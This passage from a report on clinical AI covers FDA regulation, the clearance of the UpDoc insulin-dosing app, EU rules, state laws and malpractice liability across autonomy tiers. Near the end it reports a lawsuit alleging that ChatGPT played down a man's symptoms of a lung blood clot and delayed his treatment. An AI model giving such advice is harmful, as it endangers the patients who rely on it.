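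### What the comments asked for

Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the October 19 deadline. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, supported the two axes but wanted objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Without these, two companies could describe similar products differently, and two FDA reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same product.

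The Chamber also warned against sharp steps in the grid, where a small change in how someone describes a device would greatly increase the evidence required. Companies would then design products to stay below the step rather than to reduce risk. The decision-support exemption already creates a similar incentive.

The Chamber objected to the word "competency" because it implies that a system has general, humanlike ability. It wanted the FDA to test specific tasks instead, which fits the function-by-function approach of earned autonomy. The Chamber also opposed treating every tool for patients as riskier, arguing that a tool that prepares someone for their next appointment is very different from one that tells them to change a dose today.

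Others want more regulation. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that standards for monitoring AI are looser than they should be. Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, including those not marketed for health. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside the FDA's authority, so they can give patients more directive advice than a regulated device might be allowed to give.

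### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how software can go beyond advice under the current rules. McGuireWoods reports that its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. The FDA's records confirm the clearance but not that description.

In a letter dated December 23, FDA (2025) cleared an app that tells patients what insulin dose to take next. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin use by voice or chat. A clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose, and the software calculates each new dose from those settings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires future updates to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", so the same inputs must always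 produce the same dose.

Neither record mentions a language model. Later in 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. The two accounts may be compatible if a language model handles the conversation while fixed rules choose the dose, which is how Innolitics describes the product. In that case, the FDA cleared a dose calculator with a conversational interface, and the clearance is poor evidence that the agency would let a language model choose a dose.

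With UpDoc, the clinician authorizes the rules, and the software then tells the patient each new insulin dose without anyone having to approve it. Innolitics calls this "clinician-supervised", but it is PHTI's level 3 and a narrow form of Act-Autonomously, even though the patient still injects the insulin.

By default, each adjustment can change the insulin dose by at most 20%. The software can raise the dose only every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, but it can lower it daily, and repeated decreases trigger a clinician's review. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and directs them to seek medical attention. A dose that rose 20% a week would double in four weeks, so the maximum dose set by the clinician matters at least as much as the 20% limit.

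The company did no clinical testing. The FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an earlier insulin calculator, and relied on tests of the software, its security and whether people could use it safely. This evidence seems adequate for the dosing rules if the earlier calculator worked well. It is weaker for the conversation, where the software could make a new kind of error, such as mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" and then applying the rules correctly to the wrong number.

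### Europe grades the decision

The European Union has no comparable exemption for advisory software. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, the second-lowest class. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess any device in class IIa or above. The antibiotic tool that a US company could sell without review would therefore probably need outside assessment in Europe.

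Rule 11 classifies software along something close to the consequence axis in the FDA's paper. The activity axis has little effect on the classification, so a European company gains much less from keeping its software advisory.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They do not have to approve every output, so a system that acts by itself could comply if someone competent monitors it and can intervene. The duty is therefore a minimum safeguard that does not limit systems to Observe-and-Suggest.

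This duty does not yet apply. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Of the laws discussed here, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to addressing rubber-stamping. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including explicit consent, with extra conditions for health data. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that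 doctors approve almost automatically might count as an automated decision, even if a doctor signs it.

### Decisions reserved for licensed people

In the United States, FDA clearance lets a company sell a device, but states decide who may practice medicine. Some states have begun to reserve particular decisions for licensed people.

Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has prohibited health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional has to make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances, though the law does not prevent them from rubber-stamping the AI's recommendation. Insurers have more freedom to automate approvals, which makes sense because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated.

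Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law on AI in psychotherapy. AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist would, and a licensed professional has to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Licensed therapists also may not use it to detect emotions or mental states. That ban is stricter than Observe-and-Suggest because it applies even if only the therapist sees the output. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling.

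Texas has required clinician review since September 2025. A practitioner may use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment if they act within their license, review all the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. This makes something close to Observe-and-Suggest the legal minimum. But reviewing a record is less demanding than reaching an independent diagnosis, so a doctor could meet the review requirement while relying entirely on the AI for the diagnosis.

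These three laws limit AI at different points, so a national company cannot assume that one tier will be legal everywhere. Utah has instead waived some of its practice rules for particular companies.

A federal bill would go further than Utah. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 that January. It would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law, if a state authorizes it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the AI. Doctronic's renewals go out under a physician's name, but under this bill the software itself could be the prescriber. Because the AI would still need a state's consent, the bill would leave the laws in California, Illinois and Texas largely intact. The House referred it to committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers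 pass it first.

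## Whether Observe-and-Suggest is the standard of care in malpractice law

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must prove that the clinician owed them a duty, fell short of the standard of care and thereby caused an injury. No US court is known to have ruled that the standard of care requires a clinician to review an AI's output before it affects a patient. The claim that Observe-and-Suggest is the standard of care is therefore a prediction about what courts will decide, or a proposal for what they should decide.

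People who call Observe-and-Suggest the standard of care usually have in mind a duty to review, which would make it negligent to let an AI act on a patient without a clinician checking its decision. But courts could also recognize a duty to use AI, which would make it negligent to treat a patient without consulting a good system, or to ignore its good advice. A doctor working under Observe-and-Suggest can satisfy both duties by consulting the AI and then deciding. The two duties can still conflict, because the case for using an AI gets stronger as it improves, while there is less reason to review its decisions.

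### Custom and reasonable care

In ordinary negligence cases, a defendant who followed the usual practice of their trade can still lose. The classic example is The T.J. Hooper, a 1932 case about a tugboat that met a storm in 1928 without a working radio to receive weather warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry radios then, but Judge Learned Hand ruled the owners negligent because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

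For most of the twentieth century, courts treated doctors differently by letting them set their own legal standard through their customary practices (Peters, 2024, *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*). Courts trusted doctors to put patients first and did not want juries to second-guess medical decisions. Nebraska's supreme court repeated this rule as recently as 2018, but twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected it by 2000, and nine others had adopted the language of reasonable care, a standard based on what a reasonable physician would have done.

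If custom sets the standard of care, a doctor who never consults an AI is safe from liability as long as most colleagues don't consult one either. Under a reasonable-care standard, a jury can still find that the whole profession has been too slow to adopt AI. Peters adds that a custom-based standard can also put doctors who adopt a good practice early at legal risk, because they are departing from what everyone else does.

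The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "restatements" of the law that courts often consult. It finalized its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice in 2024, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. According to epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), Section 5 defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances", and juries may override customary practice. Peters quotes a comment adding that a doctor cannot excuse deficient care by showing that many others provide it.

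A restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, caution that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now. The US Supreme Court cited the restatement in March 2026, but according to The ALI Adviser's *Torts*, the case was about a Colorado law on talk therapy for minors, not malpractice.

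### What experts and guidelines can prove

Under either standard, jurors usually learn from expert witnesses what competent care looks like. Peters points out that these experts often don't know what share of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, so many testify about what is acceptable instead. An expert in an AI case would have the same problem, because most doctors may officially review an AI's recommendations, but that doesn't show how many check them carefully.

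Courts normally treat clinical guidelines as hearsay, so a lawyer has to introduce them through an expert. Section 6(b) of the restatement would make guidelines easier for doctors to use. Evidence that a doctor complied with "a relevant and authoritative practice guideline" could rebut a claim of negligence, or be enough to show that the doctor met an acceptable alternative standard.

Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that patients could not use guidelines in the same way to prove negligence. They also object that guidelines often conflict, that some organizations write them partly to protect their own members, and that no court has ever held that a guideline is the standard of care.

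Because of this asymmetry, a medical society that endorsed Observe-and-Suggest would make it a legally safe choice but not a compulsory one. Suppose the society advised doctors in a guideline to review every AI recommendation before acting. Under section 6(b), a doctor who followed this advice would have a good defense. But a patient harmed by an AI that acted alone could not rely on the guideline to the same extent and would still need an expert witness.

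### How a duty to use AI could grow

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes the best-known argument for a duty to use AI. Froomkin and her colleagues assume that an AI will someday be measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, such as reading scans. Malpractice law tends to require better technology when the cost is reasonable, so using the AI would become part of the standard of care. A doctor or hospital that didn't use it would then risk losing a lawsuit whenever they misdiagnosed a patient.

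Court rulings on X-rays give some support to the idea that the standard of care can change as a technology spreads. In 1910, a Washington court did not treat the failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence. By 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough for a negligence claim. Froomkin and colleagues expected AI to spread faster than most medical technology because a hospital can send images to software located anywhere, without buying a new machine.

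Courts can also require a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labor, would halve deaths during labor and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined these predictions, but juries kept finding doctors negligent for not using the monitoring properly. The same could happen with an AI that does very well on written cases but much less well in a clinic.

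A formula from another of Judge Hand's opinions, in a 1947 case called Carroll Towing, shows how the duty to use AI could undercut the duty to review. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is how much it lowers the probability of an injury, and *L* is the cost of that injury. Suppose consulting an AI costs $5 per patient, mostly in the doctor's time, and prevents one $200,000 injury in every 5,000 patients. The expected benefit is $40 per patient, so failing to consult the AI looks negligent.

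A clinician's review is also a precaution, so the same test applies to it. As calculated earlier, the same doctor's review can prevent errors when the AI is often wrong but add errors when the AI is rarely wrong. In the second case, *P* is negative unless the errors the review prevents are much more harmful than those it adds, and skipping the review would then not be negligent even if the review cost nothing. Courts rarely have numbers this precise, but an expert witness for a hospital could make the same argument without them.

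Froomkin and colleagues describe the change in stages. While doctors are better than the AI, any doctor who uses it has to review its output. Later, the doctor and the AI together may outperform either one alone, and the standard of care would require both. Once the AI alone does as well as the pair, relying on it would meet the standard, and a doctor who overrode it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk".

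### Why Froomkin and colleagues would require a doctor anyway

Froomkin and colleagues think it would be dangerous to leave diagnosis to AI, because future systems would learn mostly from earlier systems' decisions. If the AI consistently misdiagnosed some group of patients and everyone acted on the diagnosis, the mistake might never show up in the data, and fewer doctors would have the skill to notice it.

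They therefore propose changing the law so that the standard of care requires both AI and meaningful review by a physician. They also considered a milder rule that would protect doctors who overrule an AI, except in cases of gross negligence, but worried that doctors would then overrule it too often. They acknowledge that their own proposal could make care unaffordable for some patients, who would have to pay for both a doctor and an AI.

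Froomkin and colleagues propose something close to Observe-and-Suggest as a legal reform, which would be unnecessary if existing law already guaranteed a doctor's review. Their proposal would also permit Act-with-Confirmation, since a doctor can meaningfully review a diagnosis or an order that software has already prepared. It is closer to an upper limit on autonomy than a default, because it would apply even after the AI had been shown to outperform doctors, although they expect the rule to need revisiting.

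Their assumption about AI's abilities has become much more realistic since 2019, as the MAI-DxO results show. The new restatement also makes it easier for a jury to find that the profession has lagged. But no US court is known to have held a doctor negligent for failing to use a diagnostic AI. The evidence for such a ruling is still incomplete, since the randomized trial of AI Consult in Kenya found better decisions but no clear reduction in treatment failures.

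Doctors' habits are changing faster than the case law. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of physicians responding to the AMA's 2026 survey used AI professionally, more than double the share in 2023. This is weak evidence that doctors customarily consult AI about diagnoses, because the 81% includes those who use it only to write up notes.

Some legislatures have strengthened the duty to review. In Texas, a patient harmed after a doctor skipped the legally required review of AI records could cite the statute, which is a much stronger argument than one based on custom. In a state without such a law, the patient would have to persuade a jury that competent doctors consider it unacceptable to use that particular system without review.

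### Proving that review would have helped

Even if a hospital was negligent to let an AI act alone, the patient usually has to show that the negligence more likely than not caused the injury. That means showing that a competent clinician would probably have caught the error.

The patient can easily prove that a clinician would have caught the error if the AI prescribed penicillin despite a recorded penicillin allergy. This is harder to prove for a subtle error on a scan. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists corrected only 45.5% of the AI's wrong suggestions. If a court relied on that figure alone, the patient would lose, because a radiologist would probably have missed the error too. A court would look at the particular error rather than an average, but the hospital's lawyers could cite the research.

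Some states let patients sue for a lost chance of a better outcome, and the Restatement has a section on this. In those states, a patient who lost a 45% chance that someone would catch the error might recover part of the damages. In other states, the evidence that clinicians are poor reviewers could protect hospitals that removed clinician review.

### Following or rejecting the AI's advice

Under Observe-and-Suggest, a more common question will be whether a doctor should have followed a particular recommendation. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked through the possibilities in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of an AI that recommends a drug and dose for a patient with ovarian cancer. They assume the standard treatment is 15 mg/kg of bevacizumab every three weeks. Their scenarios vary by whether the AI recommends this dose or a nonstandard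 one, whether its advice is right for the patient, and whether the doctor follows it.

In the table, a doctor who rejects one kind of dose, standard or nonstandard, gives the other.

| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Doctor's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | Not liable |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Liable |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Not liable |
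| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | Not liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Follows | Unharmed | Not liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Not liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Liable |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unharmed | Not liable |

The AI's advice makes no difference to liability in this table. A doctor who gives the standard dose is not liable whatever the outcome, and one who gives another dose is liable if it harms the patient. Malpractice law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange recommendations, but it also discourages doctors from following the AI when its recommended treatment is better.

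Two rows could change as AI becomes more accepted. A doctor who follows incorrect, nonstandard advice might be able to defend the decision by showing that competent doctors rely on the system, and a doctor who rejects correct but nonstandard advice might become liable. In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Price and colleagues predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defense well before they punished doctors for rejecting it.

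One reason is a rule that protects doctors who follow a respectable minority of their profession. If experts disagree about whether to trust an AI, the rule may protect doctors on either side. Froomkin and colleagues think it would not protect doctors who refuse to modernize after the evidence becomes clear.

The table fits treatment better than diagnosis, because a drug like bevacizumab has a standard dose but a particular scan has no standard reading. If an AI flags a tumor and the radiologist sees nothing, a jury has to decide whether a competent radiologist would have seen it, and the AI's flag may influence that decision.

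### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment based on the four rows in which following or rejecting advice led to harm. About 2,000 US adults each read one version and judged the doctor's decision. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed it more favorably than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, participants did not similarly favor doctors who rejected it.

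This differs from the table because participants found it fairly reasonable to follow an AI's nonstandard advice, even though the patient was harmed and existing law would probably make the doctor liable. A real jury would also hear expert testimony and a judge's instructions, so the result does not show that doctors can follow nonstandard advice without risking liability. But it suggests that ordinary people may accept an AI's advice as a reason for a medical decision sooner than courts do.

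In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI had also missed the brain bleed, 50.0% of participants considered the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. For lung cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%, according to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI correctly found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI.

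Information about the AI's errors reduced this effect. When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who considered the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. However, that error rate is a weak excuse, because a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants may have underestimated how useful the warning was.

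A follow-up published in Nature Health in 2026, which AJMC (2026) cites, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects who is found at fault. The AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had looked twice, as Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both scenarios, so the second look reduced the blame without helping the patient. A second look would also take up some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

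In these experiments, people read short descriptions without hearing from witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors would lose real cases. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing with the AI is more informative, and it gives doctors a reason to defer to the AI even when they have good grounds to doubt it. In November, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported research that also found doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

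This creates a problem for an Observe-and-Suggest policy, which relies on doctors to override bad advice. A patient's lawyer could also use the log that such a policy needs to see when the doctor disagreed with the AI. A doctor who records a specific reason, such as a physical exam finding that the AI did not have, should be in a better position than one who only clicked "dismiss".

### Who is liable at each tier

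The tier of an AI system affects who is liable because it determines whose decision reached the patient. The table gives the likely legal position in the United States, but it is partly a prediction because no court has worked through the four tiers.

| Tier | Clinician | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe-and-Suggest | Main target, since they made the decision | Liable for employees' negligence, and perhaps for choosing a bad tool | Hard to sue if the software only advised |
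| Plan-and-Propose | Responsible for approving the plan | More exposed if nobody rechecks later steps | More exposed if the software carries out the plan wrongly |
| Act-with-Confirmation | Responsible for releasing the action | Exposed if the workflow makes careful review unrealistic | More exposed if the prepared order contains a software error |
| Act-Autonomously | Less exposed, unless they set the limits badly or ignored a warning | Exposed for deploying and monitoring the system | Main target, especially if it promised to accept liability |

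Courts have been reluctant to hold developers liable for defective medical software when a clinician makes the final decision. This is part of why Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors will become "liability sinks", held responsible for harm the software causes. Developers have more difficulty using the clinician's role as a defense when their software acts by itself. In the European Union, a directive adopted in 2024 counts software as a product, which should make it easier to sue developers over products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

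FDA clearance usually does not protect a developer from these lawsuits. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims about a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. But in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), it blocked state-law claims about the safety of a device that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding process. Nearly all AI devices, including UpDoc's insulin software, reach the market through clearance.

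Hospitals can be liable at every tier. They are generally liable for the negligence of doctors they employ, and sometimes for that of independent doctors whom patients reasonably take to be hospital staff. They may also have a duty to evaluate the AI they buy. In Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital, a New Mexico appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for defective jaw implants that a doctor had chosen, but it left open whether the hospital had been negligent in failing to investigate them. A patient could similarly argue that a hospital was negligent if it bought a sepsis model without testing it locally.

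A hospital that moves a system up a tier may take on a larger share of the liability and still save money if injuries fall enough. Suppose it pays for a third of the harm from 90 injuries a year, the equivalent of 30 injuries. If autonomy raises its share to two-thirds, the hospital pays less only if the total falls below 45. A system that reduced injuries from 90 to 60 would help patients but increase what the hospital pays, so the hospital might refuse to adopt it.

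Contracts can change who pays for an injury. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous retinal exam IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance for the system and accepts liability for injuries that arise from it. This arrangement makes sense for a narrow test whose maker knows more about its failures than the clinic does.

The AMA wants legislatures to shift more liability away from doctors. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and wants hospitals, insurers or vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular product. Such laws would make the advisory tier fairer to doctors, but a doctor who could avoid liability simply by using a product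 as intended would have less reason to check its advice.

### Whether today's safeguards amount to a custom

Most clinical AI advises a clinician who then decides, so an expert could accurately testify that Observe-and-Suggest is common practice, but that does not make every other arrangement negligent. Companies have kept their software advisory partly to avoid device regulation, and McGuireWoods expects clinical AI to remain a support tool partly because of state rules about practicing medicine. Because regulation partly explains the practice, its prevalence is poor evidence that competent doctors consider the alternatives unsafe.

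The custom also varies by function. Automated insulin systems change doses without a doctor's approval, and some clinics use autonomous retinal exams. A doctor who prescribes an insulin system to a suitable patient hardly departs from competent care just because nobody approves each dose. Anyone arguing that Observe-and-Suggest is the standard of care for all clinical AI would have to explain why these accepted uses are negligent.

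Accreditation guidance does not contain such a rule. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, reporting of safety events and staff training, but does not assign AI systems to autonomy tiers. A patient's lawyer could use it as evidence that a hospital should have monitored its AI, but it would be weaker evidence that a doctor should have approved a particular decision.

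Professional policies come closer to establishing a duty to review AI output. An expert witness could cite the Federation of State Medical Boards' position on applying human judgment to that output. But a policy records what an organization thinks doctors should do, so a court would still have to decide whether competent doctors agree. The AMA's position also allows AI to gain authority through evidence.

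Insurers could eventually have more influence than any of these organizations. Froomkin and colleagues expected malpractice insurers to require AI soon after it proved better than doctors, and to discourage doctors from overriding it. Insurers could equally refuse to cover care that no clinician has reviewed. There is little public evidence that either requirement is now standard. Even a common requirement might reflect which risks insurers can price rather than what is safest for patients.

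### What courts have decided so far

*Who is responsible when AI makes a medical mistake?*, published by the doctors' network Sermo, describes case law on AI in healthcare as thin in 2026. No known US decision addresses whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting advice from a modern AI system. Sermo expects courts to borrow from cases about electronic health records, which tend to focus on how the doctor interpreted and acted on the software's output. If so, a court would ask whether the doctor evaluated the recommendation critically and whether a similarly trained doctor would have relied on it.

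The existing AI rulings are about other questions. In 2025, federal judges in Minnesota and Kentucky allowed contract claims to proceed against health insurers accused of using an algorithm to cut off care, Law360 reports. Those cases concern what an insurer promised to cover. A Washington trial judge ruled that a patient had no right to recordings that AI had used to help write clinical notes, according to Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. That decision could make it harder for patients to find evidence of an error, but it does not address what counts as an error.

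A lawsuit against OpenAI may test whether an AI company is liable when its product advises a patient without a clinician involved. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the suit accuses the company of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. It alleges that ChatGPT played down a man's symptoms and delayed his treatment for a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. ChatGPT only gave advice, but it did so directly to a patient, so a ruling would not settle what a doctor must do with an AI's recommendation.

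Clearer answers may take years. Most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them, and a settlement sets no precedent. A patient may also never learn that an AI influenced their care.
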